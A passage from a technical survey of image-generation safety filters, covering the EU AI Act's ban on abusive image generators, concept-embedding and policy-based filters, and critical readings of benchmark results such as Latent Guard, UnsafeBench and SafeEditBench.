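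Hosting services that run an open-weight model keep control of the filter, but services that only distribute models have less control. They can refuse to list a version built to produce abusive images, or take it down after a complaint, but they can't recall copies already downloaded. Datasets present the same problem. Hong and colleagues write that LAION-5B was taken down in December 2023, after a researcher identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it. By then, developers had already trained image generators on LAION's data.

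### The European ban

The law can apply to both suppliers and users of a generator. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, and systems that produce realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. The prohibitions take effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) confirms. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) reports that breaches carry the Act's highest tier of penalties.

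The rules differ for *providers*, who place an AI system on the market or put it into service, and *deployers*, who use one. A provider may not supply a system intended for producing such images. A provider of any other system breaks the rules if two conditions are both met:

- The system's design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, "without requiring significant technical modification".
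- The system lacks reasonable and adequate technical measures and other safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light.

The law therefore requires technical safeguards in a general-purpose image generator that could readily produce these images, but they don't have to include an output filter. The regulation's introductory text lists filtering as one option, alongside cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, restricting its use, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

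Deployers violate the AI Act's ban only if they use a system to produce the prohibited material on purpose, which includes bypassing a safeguard to do so. Producing it by accident doesn't violate the ban, and neither does using an unfiltered generator for something lawful. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A private individual who makes such images may therefore fall outside the ban, although the European Union notes that doing so may break other laws, including criminal law.

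It is less clear how the ban applies to an open-weight generator whose only safeguard is a removable filter. The regulation says that corrective measures should be reasonable given how a system is released, and it names open-source releases as an example. But neither the prohibition nor its explanation defines a "significant technical modification". A good filter might be enough if regulators consider leaving it out a major change, but if they consider it a minor one, a developer will probably also need safeguards in the training data or the weights.

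The ban also covers much less than most filters do. It leaves out cartoons, nudes that don't depict an identifiable person, gore and hateful imagery. An output filter can't enforce the rule on intimate images exactly, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. An operator can either block every realistic intimate image of an identifiable person or collect proof of consent separately.

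Evaluators also need to take care, because the prohibition on child sexual abuse material allows safety testing only where national law provides a defence.

Designers of AI systems that create child sexual abuse images could also go to prison under tougher rules that EU negotiators agreed on in June 2026, according to *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026), an AFP report in The News International.

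### Whether a removable filter is worth shipping

People who disagree about removable filters are often counting different things. In an invented example, people generate a million pictures with an open-weight model. Ordinary users who leave the filter on make 95% of the pictures, and 1% of theirs are unsafe. People who have removed the filter make the other 5%, and 40% of theirs are unsafe. The filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

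| | Filter on | Filter removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Unsafe pictures generated | 9,500 | 20,000 | 29,500 |
| Unsafe pictures blocked | 8,550 | 0 | 8,550 |
| Unsafe pictures shown | 950 | 20,000 | 20,950 |

The filter blocks nine in ten of the unsafe pictures that ordinary users would otherwise have seen, most of which they presumably didn't want. It hardly matters to these users that other people can remove the filter. But the total number of unsafe pictures shown falls by only 29%, and the filter does nothing to stop people who set out to make them. A developer can reasonably call the filter a success if it was meant to protect users from unpleasant surprises, but not if it was meant to prevent deliberate abuse.

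A supplied filter also helps honest businesses. A small company that builds a children's drawing app on an open-weight model may not have the staff to develop its own filter, and could start with the supplied one. But the benefit depends on documentation, as Rando and colleagues argued. An undocumented filter can leave a company less safe than no filter if the company would otherwise have arranged its own checks.

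A removable filter can also do harm if it replaces measures that are harder to undo. A developer who cites the filter as proof that a release is safe may put less effort into safeguards in the training data or the weights, which are the only technical ones left once a user removes the filter. This is a reason not to rely on the filter, but developers can still include one alongside those other safeguards.

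False positives matter more when users can switch the filter off. In the example, the filter would also block about 47,000 harmless pictures, more than five for every unsafe one. A user of a hosted service has to accept this or switch to another, but someone running the model at home can remove the filter, and would then also lose its protection against unsafe pictures.

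## Adding a concept to an embedding-based filter

Filters rarely detect content they weren't built to detect, so an operator's filter may miss something their service needs to block. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that NudeNet had zero accuracy on collections of weapon and cigarette pictures. With a filter like the safety checker, which compares each image with stored concept embeddings, the operator can add a category by storing one more embedding and its threshold. This takes minutes, but testing whether the new concept works and how many harmless pictures it blocks takes much longer.

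### From a definition to a threshold

An operator who wants to block firearms in a children's picture-book app, for example, should begin with a written definition, because every later label depends on it. The operator must decide whether it covers a water pistol, a museum cannon, or a cowboy with a closed holster. If two people apply the definition to the same hundred pictures and often disagree, the operator should rewrite it before going further.

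Next, the operator collects pictures that break the rule, along with safe look-alikes such as power drills, hair dryers and photographers with long lenses. The look-alikes show where the concept is too broad. Both kinds should come from the app's own generator, in the styles its users request. The operator also needs a large random sample of ordinary safe output. They then divide all the pictures into three sets, for building the concept embedding, setting the threshold and running the final test. Pictures from the same prompt should stay in the same set, or the final test will contain near-copies of pictures already used.

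The concept embedding can come from words or from pictures. Words are quicker, since CLIP's text network can turn "a picture of a gun" into an embedding at once. Names of visible things are a safer choice than labels such as "nsfw", which matched harmless pictures of Donald Trump in the safety checker. To use pictures, the operator scales the embeddings **v**₁ to **v**ₙ of *n* examples to length 1 and averages them:

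$$\mathbf{c}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_i\rVert}$$

An average of image embeddings can represent a concept that is hard to describe in words, such as an unfamiliar symbol, but it also represents whatever else the example images have in common. If most of the example images for guns show armed soldiers, the embedding will partly represent uniforms, and the filter may block an image of a parade. Averaged image embeddings also need a different threshold from text embeddings. CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space, so images tend to be more similar to each other than to texts, and a threshold near 0.20 would probably be far too low for an averaged image embedding.

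To set the threshold, the operator scores the safe pictures in the second part and decides what share of them the filter may block. With 10,000 random safe pictures and a limit of 0.5%, the threshold is the 51st highest score, so that 50 pictures exceed it. The recall is the share of unsafe pictures in the same part that exceed the threshold. If recall is too low, better examples or a narrower definition of the concept may help more than a lower threshold, which would block more safe pictures.

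Finally, the operator runs the third part twice, once with the new concept alone and once with the whole list. The first run shows what the concept detects, and the second shows what it adds to the old list, which may already block some of the same pictures. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 pictures show a firearm, and the new concept catches 8 that the old list missed but also blocks 50 safe pictures that the old list allowed. Then 8 of the 58 additional blocks are correct, a precision of about 14%. A single new category is usually rarer than unsafe content as a whole, so the same false positive rate lowers its precision more.

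### What a longer list costs

A safe image passes only if all *k* concepts on the list let it through, so false positives build up as they do when a filter checks regions separately. If each concept wrongly blocks a share *f* of safe images and the errors are independent, the rate for the whole list is:

$$F=1-(1-f)^k$$

The table uses an *f* of 0.5%. The precision column assumes independent errors, a recall of 90% and a base rate of 1%.

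| Concepts | False positive rate if independent | Highest possible rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 65% |
| 17 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 10% |
| 40 | 18.2% | 20.0% | 5% |

In practice, concepts overlap. "Nude" and "naked" probably block many of the same safe pictures. If each wrongly blocks 0.5% and four fifths of those pictures are the same, the pair blocks 0.6%. "Nude" and "weapon" might have no errors in common, and together they would block 1.0%. Whatever the overlap, the rate for the whole list lies between two limits:

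$$\max_i f_i\;\le\;F\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i$$

The list blocks at least as many safe images as the concept that blocks the most on its own. At most, it blocks the sum of what each concept blocks separately, because that sum counts every blocked image at least once. This upper limit holds even if the concepts' errors aren't independent, so an operator who needs a guarantee can plan with it.

Friedrich and colleagues measured the combined flag rate of whole filters rather than concepts. They ran LlavaGuard, the safety checker, ShieldGemma 2 and LlamaGuard-3 Vision on 1.5 million real web photographs, and the filters flagged 0.94%, 1.18%, 1.07% and 3.38% of them, respectively. By the limits above, the share flagged by at least one filter had to lie between 3.38% and 6.57%, and independence would give 6.43%. The measured share was 6.1%, so the filters overlapped a little, but their combined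 rate was still close to the sum of their separate rates. The flags were not confirmed to be errors, and concepts that all rely on one CLIP embedding may overlap more than filters from different developers do.

The operator can reduce the total share of safe images wrongly blocked by tightening every threshold. To keep that total at or below 1% however much the concepts' errors overlap, the operator must limit each of 40 concepts to wrongly blocking 0.025% of safe images. The resulting loss of recall depends on how far apart the safe and unsafe scores are. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, and each concept catches 90% of its unsafe images when it wrongly blocks 0.5% of safe ones.

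| Concepts | False positive rate allowed for each | Recall of each concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 94% |
| 17 | 0.059% | 73% |
| 40 | 0.025% | 65% |

At a base rate of 1%, tightening the thresholds would raise the 40-concept list's precision from about 5% to about 40% but lower its recall from 90% to 65%. Recall falls less if several concepts match the same unsafe image. The operator can also give more of the false-positive allowance to the categories that matter most, and delete concepts that catch almost nothing the others miss.

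Very low error rates are hard to confirm. Even if a concept blocks none of 12,000 safe test pictures, its actual false positive rate could be about 0.025%. Measuring the false positive rate for the whole list of concepts takes far fewer pictures and is closer to what users will experience.

### Latent Guard: training the comparison

A longer list would cause fewer errors if safe and unsafe scores lay further apart. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) trains the comparison to widen this gap. The filter checks prompts, not images. It is meant to be as easy to extend as a list of banned words, to which an operator can add a new president's name after an election without retraining, but also to catch other ways of saying the same thing.

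The generator's text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are roughly words, and gives each one an embedding. A plain CLIP comparison condenses the whole prompt into a single embedding, so harmless words can hide the one that matters. Latent Guard adds a small trained layer that weights each token by its relevance to the concept under test. For a concept of one token, the layer derives a vector **q** from the concept and two vectors, **k**ⱼ and **v**ⱼ, from each token *j* of the prompt. Each vector has *d* numbers. The token's weight *a*ⱼ and the prompt's new embedding **h** are:

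$$a_j=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_l/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \mathbf{h}=\sum_j a_j\mathbf{v}_j$$

For example, the prompt "a man gets murdered" has four tokens if each word counts as one. If the concept is "murder" and the value inside the exponential is 3 for "murdered" and 0 for the other three words, "murdered" gets a weight of *e*³ / (*e*³ + 3), or about 0.87, compared with 0.25 in a plain average. The weights depend on the concept, so the same prompt has a different embedding for each concept on the list. The layer does this 16 times in parallel with different trained parameters and combines the results. The program then blocks the prompt if its cosine similarity with any concept is above the threshold.

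For each concept, a language model wrote training prompts that included the concept, then rewrote each one without the harmful content, so "a man gets murdered" might become "a man gets kissed". Training pulls a concept and its unsafe prompt together and pushes the concept away from the safe version and every other prompt in the batch. With 64 concepts in a batch, each concept has one matching prompt and 127 non-matching ones. When the safe and unsafe versions share most of their words, the layer can separate them only by giving more weight to the words that differ.

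The dataset has 723 concepts and 226,104 prompts. Liu and colleagues used 578 concepts for training and held out the other 145 for testing. Some unsafe test prompts named the concept, some used a synonym, and some replaced it with adversarial text that had nearly the same effect on the text encoder. The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test prompts | Plain CLIP comparison | Latent Guard | Latent Guard trained without safe prompts |
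|---|---|---|---|
| Known concepts, named | 0.697 | 0.985 | 0.922 |
| Known concepts, synonyms | 0.587 | 0.914 | 0.607 |
| Known concepts, adversarial | 0.504 | 0.908 | 0.587 |
| Unseen concepts, named | 0.733 | 0.944 | 0.813 |
| Unseen concepts, synonyms | 0.596 | 0.913 | 0.611 |
| Unseen concepts, adversarial | 0.560 | 0.915 | 0.617 |

Latent Guard did nearly as well on unseen concepts as on known ones, and far better than plain CLIP on both. The last column shows how much the safe prompts helped. Without them, the layer still recognised known concepts by name but was not much better than guessing on synonyms, so it had probably learned to match words more than meanings. Liu and colleagues removed all the safe prompts in this test, including the unrelated ones, so the result doesn't show how much the pairing itself contributed.

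The same language model also produced both the training concepts and the "unseen" ones, and Liu and colleagues describe the two lists as similar in nature. The unseen concepts were new terms for familiar kinds of harm, so the results may not extend to something quite different, such as copyrighted characters. Variety in training did help, since the AUC on unseen concepts named outright fell from 0.944 to 0.884 when the team trained on only 75 concepts.

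Checking a prompt against all 578 concepts took about a millisecond, so computing time hardly limits the length of the list. When Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the list, accuracy on named concepts fell from 86.8% to 81.0% for known concepts and from 86.7% to 62.0% for unseen ones. The drop was smaller for known concepts evidently because many of them could stand in for one another. Half the prompts in these test sets were unsafe, however, which makes a long list look better than it would in ordinary traffic.

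Results were lower on two collections of prompts from other researchers, with AUCs of 0.873 and 0.749. Liu and colleagues report accuracies of 79.4% and 70.1%, but they chose a new threshold for each collection. An operator who keeps one threshold may get lower accuracy on new kinds of prompt. A classifier with the same architecture but no concept list, which labelled prompts safe or unsafe directly, was less accurate, at 73.7% and 65.4%.

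### Why these figures don't give a precision

Latent Guard was 86.7% accurate on unseen concepts named outright, in a test where half the prompts were safe. If its errors were evenly split between safe and unsafe prompts, its recall would be 86.7% and its false positive rate 13.3%. Its precision would then be about 87% in that test, but only 6% if 1% of prompts were unsafe.

A different threshold might do much better, but AUC alone doesn't show how much because it summarizes performance across all thresholds. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.944 would correspond to a recall of about 37% at a false positive rate of 0.5%, and an AUC of 0.985 to about 69%. The real curves may have other shapes, and what matters to an operator is performance at thresholds that very few safe prompts exceed.

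The safe prompts also don't represent ordinary use. Liu and colleagues told the language model to turn each unsafe prompt into a "very positive" one, which leaves out many borderline requests, such as a war memorial or a scene from a crime novel. Users also write many prompts that are easier than these rewrites, so the false positive rate in practice could be higher or lower than on this test set.

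Many of the unsafe prompts may also have produced harmless images, which an image filter should allow. Q16 and NudeNet together flagged only 23% of the images Liu and colleagues generated from one set of these prompts, though the two classifiers surely missed some unsafe ones. An image also has no separate word for each thing it shows. A filter could try weighting image regions as Latent Guard weights tokens, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

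### Comparing with a set of examples

A single embedding summarizes a varied category poorly. The average of the embeddings for a pistol, a tank and a grenade may not be close to any of them. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead stores many separate examples, both harmful and benign. Its system also begins by checking the prompt. A small trained network adjusts the prompt's CLIP embedding, and the system then finds the 11 nearest harmful examples and the 11 nearest benign ones. A second small network turns the two sets of similarities into a safety score.

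In an invented example, a harmless prompt has similarities of 0.59, 0.21 and 0.19 with its three nearest harmful examples, and 0.48, 0.45 and 0.42 with its three nearest benign ones. A filter that uses only the closest example would block the prompt, because 0.59 is the highest score. A filter that compares the averages of the two sets would allow it, because the average is 0.33 for the harmful set and 0.45 for the benign set. The benign examples serve the same purpose as the safe look-alikes in the procedure above, except that the filter uses them for every request.

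Zhang and colleagues found that using three or fewer neighbours gave unreliable scores, while using 20 or more brought in examples barely related to the prompt. The best number probably depends on how many examples the operator stores and how varied they are.

After flagging a prompt, the system generates the picture and blurs the regions that most resemble the harmful examples. In a test of each component, the full system removed 92.8% of nudity, as measured by NudeNet, compared with 83.2% for a version that searched for neighbours with unadjusted CLIP embeddings. This supports Liu and colleagues' finding that CLIP embeddings separate safe from unsafe prompts better after some training.

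The exact figures are less secure. The main results give 99.5% for what appears to be the same set of prompts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also reports that the system flagged about 99% of these prompts, yet that blocking every flagged prompt removed only 74.5% of nudity. Those two results are hard to reconcile. (The paper is also inconsistent about whether a low safety score means a safe prompt or an unsafe one, so anyone rebuilding the system should settle that first.)

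Zhang and colleagues say an operator can add a concept by encoding new examples, without retraining. That follows from the design, but they did not test it with a concept absent from training. They also give no false positive rate for safe prompts. Pictures generated from ordinary captions matched those captions almost as well as before (an average score of 24.45, compared with 24.56), so the system probably didn't spoil many harmless pictures. Precision can't be calculated from that score.

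### Three ways to train on new image categories

If stored words and examples don't work well enough, an operator with labelled images can train a detector. Qu and colleagues compared three ways of training one, using separate parts of UnsafeBench for training and testing.

Their simplest method leaves CLIP unchanged and adds a small trained network for each of the 11 categories. Each network has a hidden layer of 384 units, although the team calls the method linear probing and people often describe it as a linear layer. The second method, prompt learning, adjusts the embeddings of a safe phrase and an unsafe phrase for each category, as Q16's developers did with their single pair. The third is the fine-tuned LLaVA from the altered-image test, in which the team trained only a small set of added weights. The team varied which categories the instruction listed. Sometimes an unsafe picture violated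 none of the listed categories, and the correct answer was "safe". This taught the model to use the list instead of memorising a verdict for each picture.

The table gives F1 scores. Qu and colleagues also tested the filters on five outside datasets. Three of their published averages don't match the individual results, so the third column of figures shows plain averages recalculated from those results.

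| Method | UnsafeBench test images | Outside data, as published | Outside data, recalculated | Two outside sets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on CLIP | 0.859 | 0.752 | 0.703 | 0.51 |
| Learned prompts | 0.687 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuned LLaVA | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.815 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4V, not fine-tuned | 0.717 | 0.830 | 0.789 | 0.55 |

The linear layer did best on UnsafeBench images and worst on images from other sources, so it had probably learned some features specific to UnsafeBench. An operator who tested only on images from the same source as the training set would choose it, then get worse results than expected on other images. Learned prompts have far fewer trainable parameters, which may be why they fitted UnsafeBench less closely but did better on outside images. Fine-tuned LLaVA did well on both, but recalculating the averages shrinks its lead over learned prompts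 on outside images from 0.034 to 0.013.

Even the outside results provide little evidence about false positives. Qu and colleagues describe three of the five datasets as containing only unsafe images, so a filter that blocked everything would score a perfect 1.0 on them. The last column therefore averages only the other two, SMID and the MultiHeaded dataset. Scores on these two are much lower, though the order of the three trained methods stays the same. Some of the drop may come from differing definitions, because SMID records moral judgments while UnsafeBench follows a content policy.

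No test in this comparison added a twelfth category. The outside images mostly showed kinds of content already in the filters' training data, such as sex, violence and self-harm. To add a category with either of the CLIP methods, an operator can train one new detector and leave the other 11 unchanged. Each new detector adds its own false positives, as a new concept embedding does. Fine-tuning LLaVA again would change weights that all the categories share, so the operator would have to retest the old categories too.

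An operator can also name a new category in the instruction to a vision-language filter, but fine-tuning can make a model worse at following such changes. LlavaGuard, a fine-tuned vision-language model, scored zero on the weapon pictures in Xu and colleagues' test.

### Precision on generated images

Liu, Zhang, Qu and their colleagues do not report precision for a newly added image concept at a realistic base rate. The closest recent evidence covers categories that providers say their services already detect. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports precision and recall on generated images for several moderation systems, including OpenAI's, Amazon Rekognition and ShieldGemma.

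For sexual content, OpenAI's system had a precision of 98.2% but a recall of only 30.4%. For self-harm, its precision was 93.3% and its recall 14.9%. Rekognition and ShieldGemma caught more of the self-harm images (64.9% and 58.5%), but their precision was only about 9% to 18%. The study suggests that these systems do worse on generated pictures because they were trained mainly on real photographs.

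The self-harm percentages are all consistent with a total of 94 unsafe images. If that is the total, OpenAI's system caught 14 of them with one false alarm. Flagging so few images would explain the wide confidence interval for its precision, from 77.8% to 100%. Rekognition caught 61 and ShieldGemma 55, each with several hundred false alarms. The study found that the weakness persisted at every threshold.

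## Changing the written policy of a vision-language filter

An operator can add a category to a vision-language filter by writing a paragraph that describes it, without building a concept embedding or training a classifier. The difficulty is making sure the filter applies the new paragraph rather than the policy its developers trained it on.

### From an image and a policy to a verdict

The filter's image encoder, often CLIP or a similar network, turns patches of the image into embeddings. The filter puts these embeddings in one sequence with the policy text and a question such as "Does this image break the policy?" A language model predicts the first word of the answer. Because the policy is part of the input, changing its text can change the prediction.

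An answer in words doesn't show how close the decision was. Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYPAIRS*, recovered a score by ignoring every possible answer except "yes" and "no". If the model's raw scores for these two words are *z*ᵧₑₛ and *z*ₙₒ, the probability of "yes" is:

$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Raw scores of 1.2 for "yes" and 2.0 for "no" give a probability of about 0.31. A filter would show the picture at a threshold of 0.5 and block it at 0.3. Anyone who runs the model can adjust the threshold, but a commercial service that returns only text may not allow it.

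The filter can apply a new category without new training because the underlying model has already been trained on a huge number of images and texts. These probably included many pictures of roulette wheels and many sentences about gambling, so adding a paragraph that prohibits gambling can be enough for the filter to recognize it.

Most specialised filters of this type are general vision-language models fine-tuned on labelled unsafe images. They include LlavaGuard; QwenGuard, which comes from the same project but uses one of Alibaba's Qwen models; and ShieldGemma 2, a four-billion-parameter filter from Google. Each of LlavaGuard's nine categories lists what an image "should not" contain and what it "can" contain. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes LlavaGuard as only partly adjustable because an operator can exempt a category or change its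 rules but can't add a new one.

### Repairing a vague rule

Suppose the operator of the children's picture-book app writes: "Block images that promote weapons." Kitchen knives and cannons might count as weapons, and a picture rarely shows whether its purpose is to promote something. A repaired version could be:

> Block the picture if it shows a gun that looks real, in a photograph or a drawing, even if nobody is holding it. Allow guns and cannons on display in a museum, closed holsters, and obvious toys such as brightly coloured water pistols. Drills and hair dryers are not guns. This rule does not cover other weapons.

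| Picture | Vague rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cowboy drawing a revolver | probably block | block |
| Black toy pistol that looks real | unclear | block |
| Children beside a museum cannon | unclear | allow |
| Bread knife next to a loaf | unclear | allow |

The repaired rule depends on a few visible facts, such as whether there is a realistic gun and whether it is in a museum. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test set this way. Three models recorded facts about each image, and a program applied each policy's rule to those facts. For example, one policy allowed nudity only in a medical or educational setting, and another never allowed it. Separating the facts from the rule also helps an operator diagnose mistakes, because the operator can ask the model about each fact on its own. If the model correctly reports a gun in a museum but still blocks the picture,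 it misapplied the rule.

Some evidence suggests that detailed rules help, although it comes from social media posts and not from generated images. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested general vision-language models on 4,000 Bluesky posts, which they labelled themselves under Bluesky's policy. Given only a short description of each category, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding the scope and exceptions of each rule roughly halved the number of flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%.

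On a random sample of 1,000 posts, of which 2.7% were unsafe, Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 55% and a recall of 67% with the full policy. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, had the same recall and a precision of 42%. Both recall figures are based on about 27 unsafe posts, so they could easily be off by 15 percentage points or more. These figures imply false positive rates of about 1.5% for Gemini and 2.6% for Gemma. Neither model flagged any of another 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, so an operator who tested only on posts like these would underestimate how often false positives occur.

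A longer policy also has problems. Majumdar and colleagues gave the models 177 rules and asked them to cite the ones behind their verdicts on posts that Bluesky had moderated. Gemma 4 cited only about half of them. A model's citations may not reflect what determined its verdict, but rules it never cites are worth testing separately. The full policy also slowed Gemma 4 from about 61 posts a minute to 49.

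The same team tried replacing the detailed rules with about ten past decisions for each category. Gemma 4's recall rose from 67% to 92%, its precision fell from 42% to 31%, and it ran about six times slower.

### The same images under five policies

SafeEditBench, which Piao and colleagues published in March 2026, tests whether a filter's verdicts change when the policy does. They started with unsafe images from LlavaGuard's test set and used Google's image editor, Nano Banana, to remove the unsafe part of each, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators then labelled the originals and the edited versions under five policies, all written by the language model Gemini:

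- L1 prohibits little besides targeted threats, harassment and deception. The annotators judged every image safe under it.
- L2 also prohibits hate propaganda, gore and the glorification of self-harm, but has no rule against sexual content.
- L3 resembles the rules of a mainstream platform.
- L4 adds bans on showing off extreme wealth and on health information that the state hasn't approved.
- L5 prohibits kissing, tight clothing and even nude statues. Under this policy, 59% of the images are unsafe.

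The size of the benchmark is uncertain. The paper gives 128 images and their safe counterparts in one place and 62 pairs in another. The published L1 scores are all consistent with a total of 118 images, or 59 pairs. Song and colleagues list 601 test items, which would be about 120 per policy. Unless the largest of these counts is correct, one image changes the L1 score by almost one percentage point.

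The table shows F1 for every policy except L1. Nothing is unsafe under L1, which makes F1 meaningless, so the table shows accuracy instead. The last column is a plain average of the five scores, because the paper's overall scores don't match its individual results.

| Filter | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general model) | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 49.3 |
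| LlavaGuard-7B | 49.2 | 16.7 | 31.8 | 66.1 | 64.6 | 45.7 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 | 36.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 44.9 | 5.6 | 14.1 | 37.3 | 51.1 | 30.6 |
| Llama Guard | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.4 | 0.0 | 28.5 |

QwenGuard-7B's average here is almost 50 points below the 84.6 it scored on LlavaGuard's own benchmark, whose policy it was trained on. Some of that drop comes from the scoring, since F1 falls when few images are unsafe. Comparing it with the general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, avoids most of this problem. QwenGuard-7B scored 27 points higher than the general model on LlavaGuard's benchmark but 13 points lower on SafeEditBench. LlavaGuard-7B, from the same project, was less than 4 points behind the general model on SafeEditBench, so the two filters performed very differently under new policies.

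Every filter in the table except Llama Guard, which scored zero on both, did far better under the extreme policy L5 than under the conventional policy L3, probably because many more images are unsafe under L5. This contradicts Piao and colleagues' claim that models do well under the conventional policies L3 and L4 and much worse under the extreme ones. A filter that blocked everything would score about 74 on L5, and none of the 11 models they tested reached that.

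False positives and false negatives can be told apart only under L1, because the paper gives neither precision nor recall for the other policies. No image is unsafe under L1, so every error is a false positive. QwenGuard-7B wrongly blocked 84% of the images, ShieldGemma 2 55% and LlavaGuard-7B 51%. The general model also blocked 53%, so fine-tuning can't be the only reason that filters block images the policy allows.

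### Overfitting and the proposed remedy

Piao and colleagues blame the way developers fine-tune these filters. Fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce a set of answers, all based on one policy and written in one style. The model can learn to produce those answers whenever it recognises certain content, regardless of the policy it is given. When the policy changes, the learned answers are wrong. In one of their examples, L2 explicitly allowed museum displays of guns, but QwenGuard still marked a picture of an antique revolver in a display case as unsafe.

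QwenGuard also lost some of its general ability. When asked how many cars were approaching in a photograph and told to reply with only a letter, it returned a long safety report. It averaged 36.0 on four tests of general image understanding, compared with 56.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Wrongly formatted answers may account for part of that gap.

To test their explanation, the team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. The averages below come from their individual results.

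| Trained on | Method | Score on that policy | Average on the other four | Untrained model on the same four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | fine-tuning | 100.0 | 0.0 | 49.8 |
| L1 | reinforcement learning | 50.0 | 48.1 | 49.8 |
| L4 | fine-tuning | 73.7 | 44.2 | 43.9 |
| L4 | reinforcement learning | 75.2 | 43.7 | 43.9 |
| L5 | fine-tuning | 84.4 | 43.5 | 44.1 |
| L5 | reinforcement learning | 72.9 | 42.6 | 44.1 |

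Fine-tuning on L1 produced a filter that allowed everything, as expected, since every training image was labelled safe. With L4 and L5, fine-tuning did about as well on average on the other policies as reinforcement learning did, though some individual scores changed a lot. After fine-tuning on L4, the L5 score fell by 12 points while the L1 score rose by 15. This experiment is therefore only weak evidence that fine-tuning on one policy generally ruins performance on others.

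Results from Majumdar and colleagues support the overfitting explanation better. Llama Guard 4 is a general Llama 4 model that Meta fine-tuned for safety. When both models received Bluesky's full policy, the general model had a precision of 30% and a recall of 83% on the random posts, while Llama Guard 4 had 16% and 50%. With its own built-in policy, Llama Guard 4 had 9% and 42%, so supplying Bluesky's policy helped a little but didn't undo the effects of the specialised training.

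#### Rewards tied to the policy

Piao and colleagues' remedy, SafeGuard-VL, has two stages. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 100,000 pictures to describe unsafe images accurately. The model's own captions tended to leave out the unsafe details, so a more permissive model added them. This stage teaches only recognition and involves no verdicts.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own answers. The model answers several times for the same image and policy, and a program rewards each answer whose verdict matches the correct label. The method they used compares each answer's reward *r*ᵢ with the average for the group, *r̄*, and divides by the group's standard deviation, *σ*:

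$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If six of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other two earn 0, the average reward is 0.75. Each right answer then has an *A* of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The correct verdict for a picture depends on the policy supplied with it, so a model that ignores the policy should lose rewards.

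On UnsafeBench, with OpenAI's content policy as the instruction, the full version of SafeGuard-VL had an overall F1 of 72.2. ShieldGemma 2 scored 47.3, QwenGuard-7B 43.6 and the untrained model 41.7. These figures come from SafeGuard-VL's developers, who don't report precision or recall. About 40% of UnsafeBench is unsafe, so a filter that blocked everything would score around 57, well above ShieldGemma 2 and QwenGuard-7B.

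Most of the improvement came from learning to describe unsafe content, which raised F1 from 41.7 to 67.0. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 72.2. This is mainly evidence that the model recognises unsafe content better, and UnsafeBench uses only one policy anyway. The SafeEditBench results leave out this full version. A version trained with reinforcement learning alone averaged 46.9 on that benchmark, slightly below the untrained model's 49.3. A version that also learned from edited pairs of images averaged 50.4, but with so few test images, a one-point lead means little. That version might also have learned to recognise traces of editing, because an editing tool produced the safe image in each pair.

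#### Changing the policy and keeping the picture

Song and colleagues independently tested the reinforcement-learning version in July 2026. Their benchmark has 2,000 items based on 265 images and 28 policies. Almost every image appears under some policies that allow it and others that block it. For each pair of items with the same image but different correct verdicts, a filter earns credit only if it gets both right. A filter that always gave the same verdict would score 0, and one that chose verdicts by coin toss would score about 25.

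| Filter | F1 | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general model) | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning only | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 39.2 | 9.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the general model's F1 but didn't improve its score on pairs. The trained model evidently blocked more of the pictures it should have, but still classified most pictures the same way regardless of the policy.

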